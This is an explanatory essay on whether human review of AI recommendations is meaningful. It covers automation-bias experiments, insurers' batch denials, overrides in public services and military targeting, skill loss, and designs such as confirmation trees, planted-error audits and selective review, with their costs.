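In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then enter any answer they liked. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong one to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

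In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with no chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access to it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those with access were also about 12 percentage points more confident in their answers.

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Their accuracy without the chatbot fell from 47% to 33%. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on the puzzles the chatbot got wrong fell from 20% to 12%. But they still solved 71% of the puzzles it got right, so relying on it helped them cope with the deadline as long as its answers were correct.

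In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it doesn't show which one helped. Doctors and parole boards rarely get feedback like this.

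Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and the rest of the time they rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer uncritically "cognitive surrender."

It was reasonable for these people to expect a popular chatbot to solve short puzzles, and the researchers didn't tell them how often it would be wrong. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot made people slightly more accurate on average, counting both its right and wrong answers, at about 51% instead of 46%. The experiments are good evidence that people often don't check, but poor evidence of how much harm this does when the adviser is better than they are, because an AI that is wrong half the time is very different from one that is wrong 1% of the time.

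AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they are unsure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions that the AI answered wrongly. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reported that when people had access to the AI, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes helped only partly. This matters because many systems rely on reviewers to pass difficult cases to someone else, which they will do only if they notice that they can't judge a case themselves.

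Experts can correct poor AI advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians chose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI recommended the best treatment only 32% of the time, but physicians who saw its recommendation made the best decision 56% of the time. They must have corrected at least 36% of the poor recommendations, and more if they also rejected some good ones. It isn't clear that the advice helped them, though. They did better than physicians without AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

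### Do explanations help reviewers?

If an AI explains its recommendation, a reviewer should find it easier to spot a mistake. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 people, who made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 real entries to a competition for ideas to improve health equity. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, either by itself or with a written rationale.

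An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reports that people who saw the AI's recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. When the AI applied objective criteria, adding a rationale made no significant difference. On subjective criteria, people followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else. Mouse tracking showed that people who engaged more with the AI's objective reasons for rejection overrode it more often. They may have noticed that the reasons were weak, or read more closely because they already disagreed.

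The rationales made people more compliant without improving their decisions. In the conference paper, Lane and colleagues found that both groups with AI outperformed the people working alone, but seeing rationales gave no further benefit. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in a revised version, only the bare recommendations improved decisions. The rationales led people to reject more ideas that an expert panel thought should advance. The study uses that panel's opinion as its standard of a correct decision, and experts can be wrong about an unusual idea too.

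The group without AI also helps to show how much real authority the AI gained. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research, puts agreement with the AI at about 75% among people who saw its recommendations and 54% among those who didn't. Comparing the two groups suggests that the AI changed the result in at least one case in five. A manager who saw only the 75% figure could miss this and be reassured that people overrode a quarter of the recommendations.

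*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that written explanations from a language model made people rely somewhat more on AI predictions, but didn't substantially change the accuracy of people's decisions.

But some explanations do help. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people without expertise inspected products with help from an AI. Those who got only its quality scores overruled 66% of the wrong ones. Others also got an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the score, so they could check those parts for defects. They overruled 79% of the wrong scores and accepted slightly more of the correct ones.

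The difference may be how hard the explanation is to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which checking an AI's summary of a passage was as hard as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's answer. A paragraph about why an idea lacks promise is similarly hard to check.

Reviewers may also have an incentive to avoid explanations of an AI's advice. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of default. They were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation when an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

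### Would these reviewers improve a better AI?

As in the earlier example of a doctor overriding a diagnosis, review helps only if it fixes more errors than it creates. Each group's behaviour therefore implies an error rate for the AI below which its review would do more harm than good:

| Reviewers | Wrong outputs they rejected | Correct outputs they rejected | AI error rate at which review breaks even |
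|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, first experiment | 20% | 7% | 27% |
| Puzzles, no payment or feedback | 20% | 12% | 38% |
| Puzzles, payment and feedback | 42% | 8% | 16% |
| Product inspection, no explanation | 66% | 7% | 10% |
| Product inspection, with explanation | 79% | 5% | 6% |

These figures overstate the reviewers' performance, because they count every rejection of a wrong output as a correct answer. Even so, the best group would add more errors than it corrected if the AI was wrong less than about 6% of the time.

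With a very accurate AI, accepting wrong answers would be a smaller problem than rejecting right ones. Suppose the chatbot in the first puzzle experiment had been wrong only 1% of the time, and people had still accepted its wrong answers and rejected its right ones at the same rates. Accepting wrong answers would have lowered their accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and rejecting right ones would have lowered it by 7.2. In practice, they would probably have learned to trust the chatbot more and rejected fewer of its answers, both right and wrong.

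### Cigna's batches of denials

The evidence from outside the laboratory is patchier, because most systems in use are never tested with planted errors. The best-known example of apparent rubber-stamping involves the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the company's software flagged claims when a test or treatment didn't match a list of approved diagnoses. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches, and a former company doctor said he could submit 50 in about ten seconds without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, according to ProPublica, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

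At that rate, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. If each had taken five minutes, Cigna would have needed more than 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. The doctors formally had the final say on every claim, but nobody could exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, so in practice whoever wrote the list decided which claims to deny.

Cigna disputes this account. It says the software is a simple sorting tool rather than AI, speeds up payments to doctors, and doesn't stop anyone from getting care because the review happens after treatment. Patients may still get a bill, and ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal. Patients sued, arguing that their insurance plans had promised them a doctor's judgement about whether their care was medically necessary. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to go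 ahead.

The time per claim shows that the doctors weren't reviewing the files, but not how many denials were wrong. If the list was excellent, careful doctors would have reached nearly the same decisions, and the main complaint would be that Cigna promised a review it didn't do. If the list was poor, patients also lost money they were owed.

An insurer can also discourage overrides directly. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that a subsidiary of UnitedHealth had told employees to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth says the algorithm is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. An employee with such a target would have little power to override the prediction, however carefully she read each file.

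### Overrides in welfare offices, courts and hospitals

Override rates in public services vary widely. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. If the software put at least 10% of people in the wrong group, clerks corrected fewer than 6% of its errors. Clerks told researchers that they lacked time, feared questions from their supervisors or thought the software was objective. Poland later abandoned the system.

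Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a software risk score to help decide whether to investigate. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that they disagreed with the software about a third of the time. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied what happened when a technical fault caused the software to display some incorrect scores. They found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault.

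The call workers had two advantages over the Polish clerks. They had information that wasn't in the score, because they had heard the caller and could look at a family's records, and they were used to making the decision themselves. Another team of researchers found that, compared with following the software alone, the workers' decisions reduced the gap between the county's investigation rates for Black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9.

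Judges also override risk scores, but usually less effectively. Most of the overrides in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues were no better than random. Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk assessment since 2011. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges there changed how they set bail at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. A high override rate may therefore mean that people are ignoring the advice rather than weighing it.

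Hospitals provide the clearest evidence of this. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computer warnings about prescription safety. Many of the warnings were irrelevant to the patient, so dismissing them was usually correct. But doctors who see dozens of useless warnings a day start dismissing them unread and can miss an important one. These doctors exercise no more judgement than Cigna's doctors did, even though they overrule the computer almost every time and Cigna's doctors almost never did.

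### The strike on a school in Minab

Even basic facts about human review can be secret in war. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

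Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in it.

Amodei's statement is about formal authority. To judge whether the person also had real authority, an investigator would need to know whether software proposed the school as a target, what the reviewer saw and how long the review took. The number of targets isn't enough to tell, because the time for each review depends on how many people shared the work. If two people had split the 1,000 targets and worked around the clock, they would have had less than three minutes for each, while fifty people would have had more than an hour.

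The reported causes also suggest different failures. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful reviewer who checked the target against the same files could have approved it too. If commanders ignored a warning, the person who gave it had noticed the problem but lacked the power to stop the strike. Only the third cause, too much reliance on AI, involves a reviewer who could have caught the mistake and didn't. Nobody outside the investigation can yet say which of these happened.

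In an April 2024 +972 Magazine article, Israeli intelligence officers said that during the war in Gaza they spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was male. They said the system was known to be wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

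### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Experienced professionals can make both mistakes. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience got around 80% of their readings right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 20% right and very experienced ones got 46%. Experience helped a lot, but the experts still misread most of these cases, which they would normally have handled well.

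People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target, much as airport screeners search luggage for weapons. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The targets were no harder to see, but people who seldom found one gave up looking sooner. If reviewers of AI behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of its errors as it improves, even if the remaining errors are as obvious as before.

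This can cancel out the benefit of better AI, as an experiment with professional recruiters shows. According to Harvard's D^3 Institute, the researchers gave some recruiters an AI that was about 85% accurate and others one that was about 75% accurate, and told them which they had. The recruiters with the less accurate AI made better decisions. They spent longer on each application and learned where the AI went wrong, while those with the more accurate AI worked faster and relied on it more.

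Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to ensure consistent oversight rises sharply as an AI becomes more reliable, because there is less to gain from checking its work. An employer may then choose to accept occasional failures. Heavy workloads make this worse, because a reviewer with too many cases has to skip something, and checking an output that is nearly always right is an obvious thing to skip.

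### Do reviewers lose the skill to disagree?

Someone who rarely works without AI may eventually be unable to tell when it is wrong. The most discussed evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the video during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

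Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the study suggests that even established skills can fade quickly. Shaw and Nave cite it as evidence that repeated deference can wear away expertise.

Critics have questioned whether AI caused the decline. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so other changes could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more tired. He also doubted that they could lose a skill after such a short exposure to AI.

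Another result from the study supports this doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had without AI in the first. Such AI usually helps doctors find more, so the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have been working less carefully overall. Even so, a loss of skill could explain part of the decline. Settling the question would require a trial that randomly gave some doctors AI for several months and then tested all of them without it.

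*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on simpler tasks, such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to AI after about ten minutes of help did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. This could be a brief loss of motivation rather than skill. *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) describes a survey of 319 workers by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. Workers who trusted AI more said they thought less critically when using it. But the survey relied on self-reports, and people may reasonably think less about tasks that AI does well.

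How much a loss of skill matters depends on what the person is there to do. If AI finds more growths than any doctor and is always available, patients lose little when doctors can't do as well without it. They lose much more if the hospital relies on those doctors to catch the AI's mistakes or take over when it fails. The problem may be worse with newly trained doctors, who may never learn the skill.

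### When is it reasonable to defer?

Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno similarly note in *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) that relying on AI can improve poor decisions. They think what matters is whether the reviewer has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the output.

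American negligence law offers a rough test of when a reviewer should check. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose that an AI recommends a dangerous dose once in 10,000 prescriptions, and that each error causes $1 million of harm on average. Comparing the dose with the official maximum takes a doctor ten seconds, costs about 40 cents and catches 60% of these errors. The check prevents an average of $60 of harm per prescription, so skipping it would be negligent under Hand's test even though the AI is almost always right.

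Suppose the same AI gets the diagnosis wrong once in 1,000 cases, and each error does $10,000 of harm on average. Working through the diagnosis again takes the doctor 20 minutes and costs $50. If she would correct 60% of the errors, her check prevents an average of $6 of harm per case, or less if she would also change some correct diagnoses to wrong ones. She can reasonably defer to the AI on the diagnosis and still check the dose.

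The calculation changes when she has specific evidence that something is wrong, such as an allergy missing from the software's data, because an error is then much more likely than average.

People who defer to software also have to be honest about it. A doctor who signs a statement that she reviewed a file she hasn't opened misleads everyone who relies on her signature, even if the software was right. If Cigna's list was as good as a doctor's judgement, the company could have told customers that software would decide and defended the list's accuracy.

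Sometimes the employer is the negligent one, as when a hospital tells patients that a doctor reviews every plan but doesn't give her the time to.

A hospital that lets its doctors defer to software also loses evidence about whether they should keep doing so. If they approve every recommendation, its records will show perfect agreement whether the software is getting better or worse. To find out which, the hospital would need to track patients' outcomes or have doctors diagnose a sample of patients without the software.

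## Can the human role be made substantive, and at what cost?

Having doctors diagnose some patients without the software is one of several ways to make their role more substantive. All of them take time or money, and some stop helping as the AI improves.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who commits to her own answer first can't simply adopt the AI's. But when the two differ, she has to decide whether to change her mind, and people do this badly. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI correctly disagreed with people, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time.

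The researchers propose a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, which spares people that choice:

1. A person and the AI each decide the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

The tree was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second person chose the AI's answer 71% of the time. The tree did worse than AI advice when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. In those cases, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who received AI advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

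The tree needed a second person in about a fifth to a half of cases. Berger and colleagues also built it from answers that people had already given separately. In a working hospital, doctors might take less care if they knew a colleague would settle disagreements.

The procedure fails when people are close to guessing, because a second person who is guessing sides with a correct AI only half the time. On one set of hotel reviews, people working alone spotted fakes 51% of the time and the AI 87%. In some versions of that experiment, people who saw the AI's advice with an explanation did better than the procedure.

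The tree can also fail when people are good at the task but the AI is much better. In a yes-or-no decision, it departs from the AI's answer only when two people independently reject it. If each person is right 80% of the time, both will reject a wrong answer 64% of the time and a correct one 4% of the time. Their joint rejection is therefore 16 times likelier when the AI is wrong. That is much stronger evidence than one person's disagreement, which is only four times likelier, but an AI that is wrong 1% of the time calls for evidence 99 times likelier. If everyone's mistakes are independent, the results are:

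| AI accuracy | Accuracy of the tree | Cases that need a second person |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 32% |
| 90% | 92.8% | 26% |
| 95% | 94.4% | 23% |
| 99% | 95.7% | 21% |

With these people, the tree makes decisions worse once the AI is right more than about 94% of the time. The real limit is usually lower because different people tend to make the same mistakes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, compared the tree with a majority vote of three people across six datasets. The tree was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six.

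The tree would therefore help a hospital that must involve people in every decision, but not one that is free to use the AI alone. With the tree, at least one person supports every final answer, but a single doctor no longer has the last word, because the AI and a colleague can outvote her.

### Splitting the cases

An organisation can let the AI decide some cases and give people the rest, instead of having people check the AI's answers. Computer scientists call this "learning to defer," because the software learns which cases to hand over. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives the rule that minimises mistakes, which is to give a case to the person only if they are more likely than the AI to be right.

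Suppose that on sharp scans the AI is right 99% of the time and a radiologist 95%, while on blurred scans the AI is right 70% of the time and the radiologist 80%. Each scan should go to whichever of them is more accurate, so the AI should read the sharp scans and the radiologist the blurred ones. She has real authority over the blurred scans because she reads them herself instead of approving a recommendation. But if the AI's accuracy on blurred scans rises to 85%, the same rule assigns every scan to the AI.

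The rule works only if the system can recognise the cases it is likely to get wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases by themselves. Designers may have to specify when a system should do so, for example when a benefit claimant's income records contradict each other.

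Splitting the work can also make people less accurate. When one outcome is rare, systems tend to hand people a disproportionate number of cases with that outcome, according to *Too Much of the Same* (2026). A radiologist might then see far more cancers than usual, which could distort her judgement. A steady supply of difficult cases may also tire her. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the typical number. It proposes software that accounts for how many cases a person has already handled.

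An organisation shouldn't let the people doing the work decide which tasks go to an AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who were more confident in themselves handed fewer tasks to an AI, even after the researchers controlled for how accurate participants thought the AI was. Measured accuracy on past cases would be a better basis for that decision than self-confidence.

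### Testing the reviewers

Where people check the AI's answers, an organisation can plant errors to see how many they catch. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests doing this regularly and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. *Human review*, from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, suggests a similar test called "mystery shopping." Neither document gives results from organisations that have tried it.

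Planted errors make it practical to measure how well a reviewer catches an AI's mistakes. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, 1,000 ordinary cases contain only about ten errors, too few to judge a reviewer by. Planting 100 errors among 10,000 cases adds 1% to the workload and is enough to measure a 60% catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. It also makes errors more common, which may encourage reviewers to keep looking for them.

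But a reviewer may learn to catch only the kinds of error that managers think of planting. The organisation must also withdraw every planted error before it affects anyone.

Audits of real decisions should include those where the reviewer agreed with the AI, because these contain the AI errors that reviewers let through. Auditing only overrides would catch correct AI answers that reviewers changed to wrong ones, but a reviewer who approved everything would appear to have a perfect record. The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10% of decision logs.

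As early as 2019, the ICO said organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A careful reviewer can show this by catching planted errors, without overriding good advice. Her results could also help her employer prove to a regulator that its reviews are real.

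### Time, information and protection

A reviewer may be able to catch errors but have no time or permission to correct them. In the Polish job centres where clerks changed 0.58% of the software's results, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, according to EDPS. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many notices went out without a proper review.

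The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses this problem for companies that manage workers through an app, such as delivery services. The text on EUR-Lex requires the people who oversee automated decisions to have the competence, training and authority to override them. It also protects these overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024).

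Protection from punishment doesn't give a reviewer a reason to disagree with her employer. In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, which EDPS describes, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more inclined to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests first. Incentives may help, since payment and feedback doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

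Enough time for reviewers is the most expensive thing to guarantee. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift and rest periods after demanding decisions. But reviewers also need to know what to look for. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks.

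### Goals, thresholds and appeals

People can also make decisions about the whole system instead of individual cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which people study many results over time and then retrain or redesign the system.

Suppose an AI estimates each woman's risk of breast cancer, and a screening programme recalls everyone with a risk of at least 3%. The programme's managers consider lowering the threshold to 2%. If 400 women have risks between the two, averaging 2.5%, the managers' choice decides all 400 recalls at once. Lowering the threshold would find about 10 more cancers and give 390 healthy women an alarming letter and unnecessary tests.

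This takes far less time than reviewing every scan, but a bad threshold affects everyone. People who oversee whole systems can also lack real authority. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

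Appeals bring people back into individual decisions, but only when someone objects. They work best alongside oversight of the whole system, because several successful appeals about the same problem can reveal a fault that also affects people who never complained.

### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

Better review is of little use if an organisation shouldn't be using the system at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and sorts them into three groups. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches have the same problem: agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

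Green's more serious charge is that these policies legitimise faulty systems. An agency can praise its algorithm as better than human judgement, then answer critics by saying that a human makes the final decision. Austria's employment service said its algorithm was objective and precise, but also called it merely a "second opinion." Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives were partly at fault, but the chief was responsible for using such an unreliable system.

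Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead, in two stages. An agency would first have to publish a case showing that using the algorithm doesn't violate fundamental rights, that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, and that the algorithm is trustworthy. If staff are supposed to oversee it, the agency would also need experimental evidence that they can. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

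This would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones, and a council without technical expertise might approve whatever it received. But it puts responsibility on the people who choose the system. Green would also let an algorithm decide when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, since too much human involvement could make the results worse.

A defender of individual review could reply that it gives the affected person someone who can answer them. A courier can't learn from a council's approval of a system why a delivery company closed his account. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, shares Crick's concern for the person affected and argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the professional who uses the AI.

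This reply justifies having someone available to answer the courier, but not having someone approve every decision in advance. The Platform Work Directive requires both when a company closes an account, because a human must make the decision and the worker must get written reasons and access to a contact person. If he asks for a review, the company must reply within two weeks. A contact person could handle most of the explanation and review even if software had made the original decision, provided she had the power to correct it. Green objects that people can use such rights only after a decision has harmed them. A right to an answer is therefore useful in addition to institutional oversight, but would replace it poorly.

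### What would 10,000 decisions cost?

The cost of review depends heavily on which cases people see. Consider an organisation that makes 10,000 decisions a year, under these invented assumptions:

- The AI is wrong in 2% of cases, or 200 in total.
- A reviewer spends 15 minutes on each case and costs $60 an hour.
- She corrects 60% of the errors she sees and spoils 1% of the correct decisions.
- The 1,000 cases about which the AI is least certain contain half of its errors.
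- All mistakes are equally harmful.

| Cases reviewed | Hours | Cost | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 2,500 | $150,000 | 120 | 98 | 22 |
| Random 1,000 | 250 | $15,000 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Least certain 1,000 | 250 | $15,000 | 60 | 9 | 51 |

A reviewer who checks every case catches the most errors, but she also changes almost as many correct decisions to wrong ones. Each error removed costs about $6,800, compared with about $290 when she reviews only the uncertain cases. Those cases may be harder for her too, but even if she corrected only 40% of their errors, she would remove more errors overall than by reviewing every case.

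The result depends on how often she changes correct decisions to wrong ones. If she never did, full review would remove 120 errors instead of 60. Removing the extra 60 would cost $135,000, or $2,250 each, which could be worth paying where a mistake might kill someone.

Reviewing a random sample corrects few errors directly, but it can reveal a fault that causes many. Suppose 80 of the 200 errors occur because the software misreads seasonal workers' income. By midyear, the reviewer would probably have caught two or three of them in the sample. If she recognised the pattern from those, fixing the software would prevent about 40 errors in the rest of the year. Reviewing only uncertain cases could miss the fault if the AI was confident about those workers. The organisation might therefore do best to review the uncertain cases and a small random sample of the others.

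The hybrid confirmation tree would be the worst choice here. If people working alone were right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, using it on every case would take about 3,000 hours and raise the number of errors from 200 to 464.

### Which remedies survive a much better AI?

Suppose the AI improves until it is wrong in only 20 of the 10,000 cases, and the reviewer performs as before. If she reviews everything, she corrects 12 errors and spoils about 100 correct decisions. Even if she reviews only the 1,000 least certain cases, she does more harm than good, correcting 6 errors and spoiling 10 correct decisions. She helps only if the AI can identify its likely errors more precisely. If half of its errors fall among 100 uncertain cases, she corrects 6 and spoils 1 correct decision, in 25 hours a year. With only about two cases a week, she would need other work to keep her skills.

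Learning to defer would also leave her very few cases, mostly those where she knows something the AI doesn't. The hybrid confirmation tree would need much better people. Two who were each right 90% of the time could improve on an AI only if its accuracy was below about 98.8% and their mistakes were independent. Independent judgements on a random sample would still be useful as a warning, since a sudden rise in disagreement could mean something had gone wrong.

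Planted errors and audits would still work, but they might show that reviewers were making decisions worse. An organisation could then stop the reviews, or keep testing a few people so they would be ready to take over if the system failed.

Fewer people would need time and protection, but those people might have more power. The EDPS recommends that overseers be able to halt a whole system when they suspect a general fault, without fear of reprisal. Someone who stopped a faulty update on its first day could prevent more errors than a reviewer would correct in years.

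Setting goals and hearing appeals should last longest as human roles, because they don't depend on a person predicting better than the AI. But an AI could recommend thresholds and draft the answers to appeals. A committee that approved every threshold the AI proposed could be a rubber stamp too. If the committee made only one decision a year, it would take a very long time to find out whether its involvement made any difference.
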